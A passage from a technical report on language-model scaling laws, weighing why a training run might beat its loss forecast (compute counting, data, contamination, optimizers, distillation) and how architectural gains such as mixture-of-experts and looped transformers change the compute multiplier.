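The number c measures how fast scores rise among models with equal loss. The estimate is 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, and dividing 6.9 by 13.3 gives the 52% mentioned at the start of the report. The equation accounts for 90% of the variation in scores, and the result hardly changes when loss is measured on web text or miscellaneous text instead of code.

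That robustness weakens the objection to loss on code that recent models have simply seen more code. The problem that Lourie and colleagues found remains, because results can agree across 19 whole models on an index of many tests and still reverse on a single test.

The date in the equation stands for everything that improved over time without lowering loss. Post-training is the obvious candidate, but longer reasoning would have the same effect, as would pre-training data that helps more on the tests than on the text used to measure loss. All 19 models were reasoning models, so the estimate leaves out the one-time gain from introducing reasoning. At 6.9 points a year, closing the gap between GPT-4o and o3 would take about three years.

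Epoch AI finds that progress on the ECI sped up around the time reasoning models appeared and laboratories put more effort into reinforcement learning. A forecast based on the earlier calendar trend would therefore have been too low.

### Working back from a surprising score

Suppose the invented model with 10^26 FLOP scores 75% instead of the forecast 60%. If the S-shaped curve is right, the loss must be about 1% below forecast, which under the invented loss law would take about 2.5 times the compute. But post-training could produce the same score with no change in loss, by moving the middle of the curve from a loss of 1.84 to about 1.86. Chance also explains some surprises, because a model with a true ability of 60% has a standard error of about 5 points on a test of 100 questions.

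Scores from the model before post-training help to separate these explanations, if the developer tests the old and new models with the same prompts and number of attempts. The pattern across tests also helps, because a lower loss should raise many scores together. Scores should rise a lot on tests in the steep part of their curve of score against loss, and little on tests near chance or near the ceiling. If a model improves greatly at coding and mathematics and hardly at all elsewhere, post-training or a change in the data is a more likely explanation than a generally better predictor.

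A late change in the training data can affect test scores even before post-training. When Meta included practice questions from GSM8K in the last stage of training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the model's score on that test's validation questions rose by 24%. The same change made a negligible difference to the 405-billion-parameter model. A surprising score on one test is therefore especially weak evidence when the model is small.

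An exceptional pre-training run can also produce an ordinary test score. At 10^25 FLOP in the invented example, a loss 1% below forecast raises the score from 28% to 33%, and that five-point difference is about one standard error on a 100-question test. If the laboratory published only the score, readers could not tell that the run had beaten its loss forecast.

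## Causes other than architecture for a better-than-forecast result

Several things besides a new architecture can make a run beat its forecast: more compute than outsiders assumed, better or different data, test questions in the training data, a better optimizer or learning-rate schedule, small runs so poorly tuned that the forecast based on them was pessimistic, and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one).

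None of these checks needs another large run, and the cheapest come first:

1. Recount the compute, including any spent on producing training data.
2. Retune some of the small runs, refit the curve and see whether the gap shrinks.
3. Test the model on questions that people wrote after the developer collected the training data.
4. Find out whether a stronger model wrote any of that data.
5. Train small models with the old recipe and one change at a time, starting with the new data and then the new optimizer and schedule.

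Architecture may explain whatever remains of the gap, but the size of that remainder is only approximate because the gains from different improvements overlap. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured several changes to small models separately, and the gains multiplied together to a compute multiplier of 21.7. When they made all the changes at once, the multiplier was 7.9.

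| Cause | Loss | Test scores | Smaller models in the family | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More compute than assumed | Falls along the old curve | Rise together | As forecast | Count parameters, tokens and generated data |
| Better or different data | Falls most on text like the new data | Rise most on related tests | Improve if they use the same data | Compare losses on two fixed texts; train a small model on the new data |
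| Test material in training data | Hardly changes on unrelated text | Jump on older public tests | Jump on the same tests | Use new questions; search the training data |
| Better optimizer or schedule | Falls on all text | Mostly follow the loss | Usually improve too | Swap it in at small scale, with both versions tuned |
| Poorly tuned small runs | Normal, but the forecast was too high | Normal for the loss | Improve after retuning | Retune and refit |
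| Distillation | Falls most on text like the teacher's | High for the compute | Often gain most | Trace the data; count the teacher's compute |

### Miscounted compute

Developers know their own compute, so this explanation applies to outsiders' forecasts. Outsiders often estimate compute by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the chips' top speed and the share of that speed the run achieves, called utilization. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a comment in an online debate about AI progress, lists utilization figures from 30% to 55% for five systems between 2019 and 2025. A wrong guess about utilization alone could put an estimate off by nearly a factor of two.

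Such an error can explain a surprising test score more easily than it can explain a large gap in loss, because at 10^27 FLOP even doubling the compute would barely lower the loss.

The usual count leaves out some compute. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) trains models on paraphrases of their original text, but does not count the compute used to write the paraphrases as training compute, because that work can happen separately. If the paraphrasing model is as large as the model being trained, reading a passage and writing a new version of the same length takes about four operations per parameter for each token of the new version. Training on that token takes six, so the published figure would omit about 40% of the compute spent on the paraphrased text.

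*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, describes how people can count the same improvement twice. If a laboratory buys more chips, communication between them might cut utilization from 60% to 40% until engineers restore it. Someone could call the repair a 1.5-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency and also count the new chips at 60% utilization. The only change since before the purchase is that the laboratory has more compute.

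### Tuning and optimizers

A forecast is too pessimistic if the small runs waste compute and the large run doesn't. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) trained a 100-million-parameter model up to twice as fast by tuning only the learning rate in a widely copied recipe. If every small run under the invented law wasted half its compute, the forecast loss for 10^27 FLOP would be 1.811. A well-tuned large run would reach 1.800, which is 0.6% lower.

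That assumes the waste is the same at every size. If the waste is greatest in the smallest models, as with the long warmups in Porian and colleagues' experiments, the large run tends to fall short of its forecast.

Weak baselines have also inflated the speedups claimed for new optimizers, which earlier papers typically put at 1.4 to 2 times over AdamW, the standard choice. Wen and colleagues tuned eleven optimizers separately and found that the largest speedup over AdamW was 1.4 times at 0.1 billion parameters and only 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) reports a similar figure for Muon, a newer optimizer, which needed 10 to 15% fewer tokens than AdamW to reach the same loss in models of up to 4 billion parameters. Both results suggest that the debate comment's estimate of about two times for Muon is too high.

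At 10^27 FLOP, a multiplier of 1.1 lowers the loss by about 0.04% under the refit, far too little to notice against a forecast. A change of optimizer is therefore a poor explanation for a large gap, unless the old optimizer had stopped working properly at that scale. The learning-rate schedule can matter more, because larger models gain more from decay and some developers leave it out of their small runs.

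Wen and colleagues also found that the loss curves of different optimizers can cross several times as the learning rate decays, so a lower loss partway through training is weak evidence that one recipe will finish ahead of another.

Optimizer changes can raise some scores more than others. *Learnable Multipliers* (2026) tests a method that lets a model learn the overall scale of its weight matrices. In a model with about half a billion parameters, the average score was 30.80% with Adam and 31.88% with Muon, and the method added 1.1 to 1.2 points to either. The gains were larger on mathematics and reasoning than on knowledge. Uneven gains usually suggest a change in data or post-training, but this result is a reason to check the optimizer settings too.

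### Test questions and stronger teachers

Developers often look for test questions in their training data by searching for matching strings. *BAITBENCH* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that this search misses paraphrased questions, and that contamination can also come through datasets derived from a test. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a more thorough audit, which compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items by exact wording, near-duplication and meaning. Such an audit would be much harder for trillions of tokens of pre-training text, so testing the model on new questions is often more practical.

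Scores can rise without leaked questions if the training data includes more examples of the same kind of task. In an analysis of 56 language models, those trained after November 2023 substantially outperformed older ones on MMLU and GSM8K, even after the researchers controlled for pre-training compute. The advantage vanished when they trained every model on the same practice data for each test. A developer can give the old and new models the same training before crediting a better score to better pre-training.

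Contamination can affect the loss too. If the training data contains copies of the supposedly held-out text, a large model can memorize more of them than the small models used to make the forecast. Its loss could then fall below the curve only at large scale, which people would also expect from an architecture that works best at that scale. Measuring the loss again on newly written text would distinguish the two explanations.

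Distillation is easier to miss because the training text may be legitimate. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the teacher's training compute. The 3% doesn't include the compute used to train the teacher. A forecast fitted to models that learned from ordinary text would greatly underestimate such a model's performance.

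A laboratory's largest model is less likely than its smaller ones to have a stronger teacher. But the teacher doesn't have to be larger, because a developer can train a new model on answers that an older one produced by reasoning for longer. The source of the training data therefore matters even for a record-sized run.

### A test that separates data from architecture

*LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) compared over 6,000 saved versions of models by plotting each one's loss on one text against its loss on another. Versions from the same recipe fell along a smooth curve, and further training moved them down it. Changing the training data shifted the whole curve, but changing the model size, optimizer settings or architecture hardly moved it. This held even for a switch from a transformer to Mamba, which keeps a running summary of the text instead of looking back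 at every token.

If a new model is further down the old curve, better data is an unlikely explanation, but compute, optimizer or architecture could still explain the result. If the model is on a different curve, the developer probably changed the data. A small shift is weak evidence of this, because the team trained its own models at only about 0.4 billion parameters, and some public models departed from the expected curve for reasons the team couldn't confirm. A model on a new curve may also have a new architecture, which this test would not detect.

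The slope of loss against compute is less helpful for telling better data from better architecture, because better data can make the curve steeper. In experiments with over 2,000 models on 23 versions of a text collection, filtering and rewriting the text changed the scaling exponent as well as the constant in front of it.

### Patel and Han's experiment

Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argued from professional experience that better data had contributed far more than most changes to models and optimizers. In September 2026, Patel and Han published an experiment that quantified this comparison, using an open model recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the collections from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. Each recipe included the optimizer, schedule and initialization, so their "model" gains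 cover more than architecture.

They trained combinations of the two at five budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP, all with the same tokenizer. For each combination and budget, they tried several model sizes and used loss on held-out text from the same collection to find the best size. They then scored the models on OLMES, a group of ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice.

The researchers calculated their compute multipliers by comparing recipes or collections at equal scores rather than equal loss, because comparing losses would have favoured models trained on text similar to the text used to measure loss. To reduce noise in the scores, they trained at least three copies of each model behind their scaling curves, with different random seeds.

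| Improvement | Gain from 2019 to 2025 at 10^19 FLOP | Gain per year, with uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 12.0 times | 1.51 (1.45 to 1.57) |
| Model recipe | 3.7 times | 1.24 (1.19 to 1.29) |
| Both together | About 15 times, from the yearly rate | 1.57 (1.49 to 1.65) |

Multiplying the two separate gains gives 44, almost three times the joint gain. Patel and Han describe the gains as mostly independent, because adding a data effect to a model effect explained 88% of the variation in scores across all 49 combinations at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP. But since the joint gain is so much smaller than 44, the savings in compute seem to overlap, as they did for Gundlach and colleagues.

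The biggest limit is scale, since 10^19 FLOP is a hundred-millionth of 10^27. Small models have little capacity, so removing poor text helps them a lot. Patel and Han expect it to help large models less. Patel and Han also think model changes mattered mainly because they made large runs possible, by preventing instability and easing memory limits, and an experiment with small models can't measure that benefit.

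The choice of tests also mattered. Models trained on the Pile did worse than those trained on the older OpenWebText, probably because the Pile's patents, code and medical papers were little help with questions in ordinary English. The GPT-NeoX recipe scored below GPT-2's at the largest budget, although it had a lower loss on educational web text. Patel and Han tuned mainly the learning rate and warn that the uncertainty about model changes is larger than their ranges imply.

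### Work that credits model changes with more

Gundlach and colleagues give architecture a much larger role. They account for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Replacing LSTMs, an older kind of network, with transformers contributed a factor of 352, and the Chinchilla correction contributed a factor of 3.7.

These figures don't contradict Patel and Han's, whose 2019 baseline was already a transformer. They also depend on a long extrapolation, because the largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters and the 352-fold figure is for about 10^22 FLOP. The team acknowledges that better settings for LSTMs could narrow the gap. The team also found that later changes to the transformer made little difference to the scaling exponent.

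The NanoGPT speedrun poses a more direct challenge. Contestants train a model of about 124 million parameters to a fixed loss as fast as possible on a fixed dataset. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, counts 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026. Those records cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup, and none of it came from better data. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* estimates that nearly all of the speedup came from doing fewer operations, and that architectural changes such as new activation functions and skip connections contributed most.

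The speedrun's gain is far more than 3.7-fold in six years, but the contestants were optimizing for one model size, one dataset and one target. The contest's founder has said some of the tricks are unlikely to scale. METR attributes about 21-fold of the gain to relatively shallow or moderate changes, such as adjusting settings and adopting new software. The speedrun shows that a standard recipe can leave much room for improvement at a particular scale, so forecasts fitted to lightly tuned small runs may be unreliable.

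*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* also argues that people confuse better text with better use of text. Later copies of the smallest GPT-2 needed about a tenth as many training tokens to match its score on one test, but the original had probably repeated a small dataset many times. The essay's estimate for better text alone is a 2- to 4-fold gain. Repetition is unlikely to explain Patel and Han's result, though, because a run of 10^19 FLOP at 20 tokens per parameter needs about 6 billion tokens, and OpenWebText has about 9 billion.

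The debate comment cites Gopher as evidence for better algorithms because it matched the HellaSwag scores of two newer model families with about a tenth of the compute. A reply notes that Gopher's training collection contained about 20 times as much book text. Either explanation could be right, since the developers changed both the data and the training recipe.

The two sides disagree partly because they measure different things. *I don't think it helps support the idea that it's data*, another comment, objects that Gundlach and colleagues measured loss on pre-training text, whereas better data probably helps more on downstream tests. Patel and Han's tests could overstate the benefit of better data if the newer collections suit those tests. Data should therefore be one of the first causes to check when test scores are surprising, but Patel and Han's ratio of 12.0 to 3.7 is a poor guide to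 how much data lowers loss on fixed, unrelated text.

### When removing a bottleneck looks like a broken law

If the recipe for the small runs has a bottleneck, the fitted curve includes its effect. In August 2026, Millidge listed five things that scaling needs: a suitable training objective, data with enough learnable detail, an architecture that remains stable as it grows, an optimizer that keeps making progress, and infrastructure that can handle the run. A fault in any of them can become serious in a large model even if it was almost harmless in a small one.

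Suppose that, under the invented law, a stability problem forces developers to train larger models with overly cautious settings. These settings waste no compute at 10^21 FLOP, but each tenfold increase in compute beyond that reduces the useful share of compute by a quarter. The small runs then follow a flatter curve, with an exponent of 0.131 instead of 0.15, and the forecast loss for 10^25 FLOP is 1.938. If engineers fix the problem before the large run, its loss is 1.900, which is 2% below the forecast and equivalent to a 3.2-fold increase in useful compute.

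A large run can beat its forecast because the developer fixed a fault in the training recipe after fitting the curve. Small runs with the fix would have followed a steeper curve, but to an outsider the scaling law would seem to have broken. Retraining a few models with the fix at 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP would reveal this. If the fault appears only above a certain size, retraining small models won't reveal it, and the developer would have to do a larger run without the fix.

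A run may beat its forecast because of a bug fix rather than a change in architecture. In the NanoGPT speedrun, an AI system discovered that the compiled code had been ignoring one of its settings, a bug that people had missed for months. Correcting a bug could produce the same loss curve as adding a normalization layer that stabilizes training, although only the new layer would be an architectural change.

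Training data can limit a particular ability. Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, predicted the test scores of 92 open models from their size and number of training tokens. Adding details of the models' architecture and data reduced the average error by 3 to 28%, depending on the test. The share of code in the training data was among the most useful details. Models with more than 20 to 25% code did better on the HumanEval programming problems but worse on several language tests.

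Scaling up a model trained on little code may produce a poor scaling curve for programming. Adding code to the training data would then raise the score above that curve with no change in architecture. Liu and colleagues found that architectural choices unrelated to size had minor effects, but they compared existing models and excluded mixture-of-experts models and alternatives to the transformer. Their results therefore don't rule out a large gain from a new design.

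They show how far an ordinary model's results can differ from a forecast based on scale. On HumanEval, predictions from size and tokens alone missed by an average of 8.1 percentage points, and adding the extra details only reduced the average error to 6.9 points.

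## What over-performance would say about architecture

A run that beats its forecast is weaker evidence of a new architecture than it seems, because the forecast normally already accounts for the architecture's effect. A developer with a new design first trains small models that use it, then fits the scaling law to their losses. If the design saves compute in the small runs, the fitted curve predicts a lower loss for the large run, so the same saving in the large run would not by itself beat the forecast.

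If a run beats its forecast, either the architecture's gain grew with scale in a way that the fit missed, the developer changed something between the small runs and the large one, or the fit was wrong. A run that exactly matches its forecast is no evidence against a new design, because the architecture can be much better than its predecessor and the forecast can already include that gain.

The argument fails if the forecast comes from an older law, such as the previous generation's curve or Chinchilla's, because the gap would then include every improvement in the recipe since that law, including those in architecture. Even so, the gap could be small. A design seven times as efficient lowers the loss of a 10^27 FLOP run by only 0.7% under the refitted Chinchilla formula and by about 1% under the original fit. Neither gap clearly exceeds the normal forecast error.

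### A constant multiplier, a steeper exponent or a break

An architectural gain can take three forms. With a constant multiplier, the new design makes every unit of compute count as m units, at every scale:

L = E + A·(m·C)^(−γ)

With a steeper exponent, the excess loss falls faster as compute grows. If the new exponent is γ′ and the two designs have equal loss at a budget C₀, the compute multiplier at any other budget is

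M = (C/C₀)^(γ′/γ − 1)

If there is a break, the designs perform equally up to some budget C_b, so the multiplier is 1 until then. Above C_b, the multiplier might jump to a fixed value, or it might grow by the same formula as for a steeper exponent, with C_b in place of C₀.

The table applies each form to the invented law from the start of the report, where E is 1.70 and γ is 0.15. The constant multiplier is 2. The steeper exponent is 0.16, and that curve has the same loss as the original law at 10^21 FLOP. The break is at 10^25 FLOP, after which the exponent is 0.20.

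| Training compute (FLOP) | Old design | Constant multiplier | Steeper exponent | Break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 2.496 | 2.418 | 2.496 | 2.496 |
| 10^23 | 2.099 | 2.060 | 2.081 | 2.099 |
| 10^25 | 1.900 | 1.880 | 1.882 | 1.900 |
| 10^27 | 1.800 | 1.790 | 1.787 | 1.780 |
| Multiplier at 10^27 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 4.6 |

All three new designs beat the old design's law at 10^27 FLOP. But if the developer fits a separate law to each new design, using runs between 10^21 and 10^23 FLOP, the forecasts for the constant multiplier (1.790) and the steeper exponent (1.787) exactly match their losses at 10^27 FLOP. Only the design with the break beats its own forecast, by 1.1%, because its small runs looked just like the old design's.

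A steeper exponent can still surprise a developer who doesn't measure it. Suppose the developer trains the new design only at 10^23 FLOP and assumes that the old exponent of 0.15 holds. The forecast for 10^27 FLOP is then 1.796, and the run finishes 0.5% lower. To detect the steeper exponent in advance, the developer needed small runs at more than one budget.

A developer can tell the forms apart by training both designs at several compute budgets, preferably over at least two orders of magnitude, and plotting the multiplier against compute on logarithmic axes. A constant multiplier gives a flat line, a steeper exponent gives a rising line, and a break gives a line that is flat and then changes. A break takes the most compute to identify, because the developer needs runs of both designs above it. If the old design also does better than expected above the break, the cause is probably something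 the two recipes share, such as the data.

### How often architecture changes the slope

Researchers long believed that architecture mostly shifts the scaling curve and seldom changes its slope. In their review of earlier work, Gundlach and colleagues cite studies from 2017 and 2022 that found little change in exponents across architectures or optimizers, and theoretical work that attributes the exponent mainly to the data. Kaplan and colleagues reported in 2020 that a transformer's depth had little effect on its scaling law. In 2021, Tay and colleagues argued that deep, narrow models do better on downstream tasks than other shapes with similar pre-training loss. A change in shape could therefore improve downstream scores without moving the loss curve much.

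The main exception was the replacement of LSTMs with transformers. According to Chen and colleagues, Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls faster with model size for transformers, which make better use of long contexts. A 2021 study of speech models also found steeper scaling for transformers.

Gundlach and colleagues measured the difference directly, using compute instead of model size. After subtracting a floor of 1.9 nats from the loss, they got an exponent of 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for a modern transformer. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an excess loss of 3.4 nats, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. Based on the fitted curves, it would need about 77 times as much at the compute budgets typical of 2017.

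The choice of baseline matters a lot for such a gain. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts transformers. The models' efficiency multiplier over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, because larger models benefit more from the steeper exponent, but their multiplier over standard transformers stays at 2. A forecast based on the LSTM scaling law would therefore underestimate each larger model by a wider margin, even if nobody had invented anything new.

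The estimates are also sensitive to the difference between the two exponents. When the team changed that difference by 25% in either direction, while keeping the curves fixed at 10^16 FLOP, its estimate of total efficiency gains up to 2023 ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, compared with 3,360-fold in the main analysis.

Undoing four changes that developers made to the transformer after 2017 lowered the exponent only from 0.093 to 0.089, and the team treats these changes as independent of scale. That is reasonable for its small runs, but if the 0.004 difference is real, the multiplier would grow roughly threefold over ten orders of magnitude. Two slopes can therefore be indistinguishable at the scale an experiment tests, yet the result can provide little evidence about how the designs compare at the frontier.

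### Mixture of experts

Mixture-of-experts models are the best-studied recent case of an architectural gain that grows with compute. They let a developer add parameters without adding much arithmetic.

In *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025), Tian, Chen and colleagues at Ant Group compared mixture-of-experts models with dense models, which use every parameter for every token. They trained over 300 models and calculated, for each design, how many times as much compute a dense model would need to reach the same loss. This multiplier was higher for models that activated a smaller share of their experts, and it rose with the compute budget. For a design that activates 3.1% of its experts, the fitted law predicts a multiplier of over 7 at 10^22 FLOP. Its constants imply that this multiplier increases by roughly a quarter for every tenfold increase in compute.

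The team then trained a mixture-of-experts model with 0.85 billion active parameters and a dense model with 6.1 billion, both on the same trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model reached a slightly lower training loss with about a seventh of the compute. This is good evidence for the size of the multiplier at that scale, but testing whether the multiplier grows with compute would take a second pair of models trained with much more of it. The team's curves also leave out the loss floor. That omission would make a constant gain seem to shrink with compute, so it can't explain the growth, but it does make long extrapolations unreliable.

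Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025), in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion with a different formula:

L = a·Ê^δ·N^(α + γ·ln Ê) + b·Ê^ω·D^(β + ζ·ln Ê) + c

N is the number of active parameters, D is the number of training tokens, c is the floor, and Ê is an adjusted count of the experts. The other symbols are fitted numbers, and α and β are negative here. The number of experts can therefore change both the size of each penalty and how fast it shrinks. In over 280 experiments, the compute saved by switching from a dense model increased with both the training budget and the number of experts.

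Other results on the slope differ. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) derives the same exponents as for dense models when size is measured in active parameters, though routing tokens to experts adds an overhead that shifts the constants. *Improving MoE Compute Efficiency by Composing Weight and Data Sparsity* (2026) finds larger gains at larger budgets from a variant in which some tokens use fewer experts than others. The theory and the experiments measure scale differently, so they don't directly contradict each other, but they leave open whether the advantage keeps growing far beyond the tested range.

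Either way, if a developer's small runs already use mixture-of-experts models, the forecast includes the gain. The gain would count as over-performance only against a scaling law fitted to dense models.

### Models that grow during training

The clearest recent evidence that architecture can change the slope comes from Chen and colleagues' September 2026 experiments. Their models have an opening group of layers, a core and a closing group. In the best version, each token at first passes through two copies of the core. Somewhere between halfway and four-fifths of the way through training, the researchers copy the trained cores to make four. Most of the training therefore happens in a shallower model that uses less compute, and the researchers add the extra depth when the model can use it.

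They also tested a "boundary operator", which rescales the signal between groups of layers and adds back the output of the first group. The table gives the compute multipliers relative to a standard transformer.

| Design | Multiplier at 10^18 FLOP | Multiplier at 10^20 FLOP | Form of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deeper model | About 1.08 | About 1.08 | Constant multiplier |
| Boundary operator | 1.12 | 1.25 | Steeper exponent |
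| Deeper model with boundary operator | 1.19 | 1.34 | Steeper exponent |
| Growing model with boundary operator | 1.30 | 1.55 | Steeper exponent |

The multipliers given earlier for larger budgets (1.8 at 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP and a projected 2.7 at 10^25 FLOP) are for a second text collection. On that collection, the growing model's multiplier was 1.6 at 10^20 FLOP.

To check the extrapolation, the researchers trained a 7.4-billion-parameter growing model with eight times the largest budget in the fit. Its loss was 0.03 nats below the forecast, which they read as confirmation that the improved exponent persists. The run is also a small example of a model beating a forecast based on its own architecture. Under the refitted Chinchilla formula, a multiplier of 1.8 at that budget lowers the loss by about 0.05 nats, so the forecast error is more than half as large as the gain it is supposed to confirm.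 The 1.8 comes from the fitted curves, not from a comparison with a standard transformer trained on the same budget. If a standard transformer had also finished 0.03 nats below its forecast, the advantage would be smaller than the growing model's result suggests.

Even if the projection holds, the multiplier would rise by only about 11% for each tenfold increase in compute, reaching roughly 3.3 at 10^27 FLOP. Under the refit, that would lower the loss by 0.4% compared with a standard transformer. A developer who had fitted a scaling law to the architecture with the growing multiplier would see no gap between forecast and result.

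### Looped transformers

Looping a block of layers makes a model deeper without adding parameters, but each extra pass takes as much arithmetic as a new block would. Whether looping helps therefore depends on whether the researchers compare models with equal parameters or equal arithmetic.

| Study | What looped and standard models share | Loss of the looped model |
|---|---|---|
| *Parcae* | Parameters and training text | Lower, but with more compute |
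| *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* | Training compute and depth | Higher, with fewer parameters |
| *SMELT* | Compute per token, parameters and memory for context | Lower |

*Parcae* (Prairie, Novack and colleagues, 2026) claims that a looped model with 770 million parameters matches a standard one with 1.3 billion. That is nearly true on Core, an average over a set of language tests, where the looped model scored 25.07 and the larger standard model 25.45. But the larger model predicted text better, with a perplexity of 11.95, compared with 12.49 for the looped model and 13.08 for a standard model of the same size as the looped one. Looping closed 87.5% of the gap between the two standard models on Core, but about half of the gap in loss.

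By a rough count, the looped model also used twice as much arithmetic per token as the 1.3-billion-parameter model. It ran the middle third of its layers eight times, so each token passed through about 3.3 times as many layers as in a standard model of the same size. The comparison shows that looping can save memory, but it doesn't show that looping saves training compute.

Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, kept the compute equal. They trained 116 models with the same total depth, using one, two, four or eight passes through the shared block, and fitted this formula:

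L = E + A·(N_once + r^φ·N_rec)^(−α) + B·D^(−β)

N_once counts the parameters that a token uses once, N_rec counts those in the shared block, and r is the number of passes. φ would be 1 if repeating a block were as good as adding new ones, and 0 if repetition added nothing. The fit gave 0.46, with a 95% interval of 0.41 to 0.53. Four passes therefore make the shared block worth about 1.9 times its actual parameters, but take four times the compute of one pass. A looped model with 410 million parameters performed like a standard one with 580 million but took as much compute to train as one with a billion.

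More compute didn't remove the disadvantage. In a test with about 20 times the largest budget in the fit, a model with four passes finished 0.061 nats behind the standard model, within the range of 0.05 to 0.08 from the smaller runs. Changing the loop mechanism to use several parallel streams of information between passes did raise φ, to 0.65, but that is still less than 1.

*SMELT* (2026), from Tsinghua University, ByteDance and other groups, reports a different result because its models can recover the parameters normally lost to looping. The researchers ran the middle half of a mixture-of-experts model twice. They made the layers narrower to offset the second pass and added experts to replace the lost parameters. Compute per token and the memory needed for context stayed within about 4% of the standard model's, and total parameters stayed within 1%.

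The looped version had the lower loss at every size and every share of inactive experts tested. Separate scaling laws gave exponents of 0.250 for the looped version and 0.237 for the standard one. The looped version saved 6.8 to 10.0% of compute at 10^20 FLOP and 14.7 to 18.0% at 10^21, a multiplier of about 1.2 at the larger budget. At 10^22 FLOP, beyond the fitted range, the estimated savings are 19.6 to 23.5%, but two of the three 95% intervals run from zero to about 50%. The saving seems to grow over the measured range, but the data can't show that it keeps growing.

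Chen and colleagues attribute the steeper exponent in their own experiments to growth and the boundary operator, not to looping itself. Their looped models needed about 6 to 16% more compute than otherwise identical models with separate parameters for each pass, and this overhead showed no sign of growing with scale. *SMELT*'s looped models have more experts and narrower layers than the standard ones, so part of the gain may come from how looping lets a developer redistribute parameters.

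Looping can also raise test scores by more than the fall in loss would suggest. *SMELT* fitted S-shaped curves relating loss to scores on the standard models, and the looped models scored above those curves. The looped model had the higher average score across 22 tests in 83 of 96 matched comparisons, and its advantage in loss was largest on code. These results complicate the earlier finding that models trained on the same data to the same loss have about the same abilities. A new architecture could beat a forecast of coding scores even if its pre-training loss is as expected.

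### How small runs can miss a gain

A break is the kind of gain that would surprise a careful developer, and the published experiments suggest several ways one could occur. One is that the small models might not scale up in the same way as the large one. Chen and colleagues' boundary operator improved the exponent when models became deeper and wider together, but gave only a constant multiplier when they became wider alone. If a developer tested the operator on models of the same depth and then trained a much deeper one, that model could beat the forecast.

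Repeated data could have a similar effect. On fresh text, Chen and colleagues found that the best number of passes through the core was between one and two at every budget. They then trained models for ten rounds on the same 100 million tokens. The best number of passes rose from about one at the smallest budget to about seven at the largest, and looped models matched the best loss of the larger standard models with 2.2 times less compute. They suggest that overfitting comes from the parameters a model stores, so extra passes add depth without making it worse. If a developer used several passes to save memory, tested the design on fresh text, and then had to repeat data in the large run, looping would help more than the developer had predicted from the small runs. Nobody has shown this at frontier scale, and the effect might be much weaker with trillions of distinct tokens.

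Poor tuning can hide a gain too. When Chen and colleagues used the standard transformer's settings to train models with the boundary operator, the loss of one small model rose by 0.0078 nats and the improvement in the exponent disappeared. *Hyperparameter Scaling Laws Across MoE Sparsity* (2026) finds that the best learning rate and batch size for mixture-of-experts models depend on the share of experts activated, as well as on compute and data. If a developer reuses old settings in the small runs and tunes only the large one, the large run could beat its forecast and seem to reveal a new property of the architecture.

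### When the better design changes with scale

Some methods that outperform the alternatives in small runs do worse than them in large ones. Xiao (2024), in *Rethinking Conventional Wisdom in Machine Learning*, calls this a "scaling law crossover" and asks how developers can compare methods at a scale where only one run is feasible. If they choose a method based on small runs, a crossover can make their large run worse than one using the rejected method. The run may still match its forecast, because the forecast is based on the chosen method's own scaling curve.

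A predicted crossover may depend on how the researchers set up the experiment. Ludziejewski and colleagues describe a 2022 study which concluded that mixture-of-experts models are more efficient than dense ones only up to a certain size. That study enlarged the models without adding training data. The benefit of experts shrinks as a model grows on a fixed amount of text, but training on more text increases it. When Ludziejewski and colleagues increased model size and training data together in the best proportion, the advantage grew with scale.

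An architecture that does worse than another in small runs but better in large ones is more relevant to over-performance, and researchers have seen this in models that are small by current standards. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) cites earlier findings that LSTMs and convolutional networks can be more efficient than transformers at small scales. In Gundlach and colleagues' fits, the LSTM and transformer curves cross at around 10^13 FLOP, about a thousandth of the smallest budget in the fit, so any such crossover occurred far below modern budgets.

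Prairie and colleagues report a more recent example. With 370 million parameters and 3.2 × 10^19 FLOP, their looped model scored 15.2 on Core, while the model without loops scored 16.8. With four times the compute, the looped model scored higher, at 20.1 compared with 18.1. But the number of parameters stayed fixed, so the model without loops could use the extra compute only to train on more text. A larger model without loops might have used that compute better.

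The point where two curves cross is hard to predict when their exponents are close. Suppose a new design has an exponent of 0.16 instead of 0.15 but starts with 5% more excess loss at 10^21 FLOP. It catches up at about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. If it starts with 10% more excess loss, it catches up at about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is roughly a hundred times more compute. Developers who choose designs by their results at one small size would reject this one in both cases, so the public record may omit some of these crossovers. A developer who trained it at several sizes would see the gap closing and could include the crossover in the forecast.

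## Reading published loss curves when the compute is not given

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published the pre-training loss of their successive models, which large laboratories had almost never done. Both plotted loss against date but left out the compute used for each run and the loss they had forecast for it. An outsider can see how fast loss fell, but has to estimate both missing figures before judging whether any run beat a scaling law.

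### OpenAI's thirteen models

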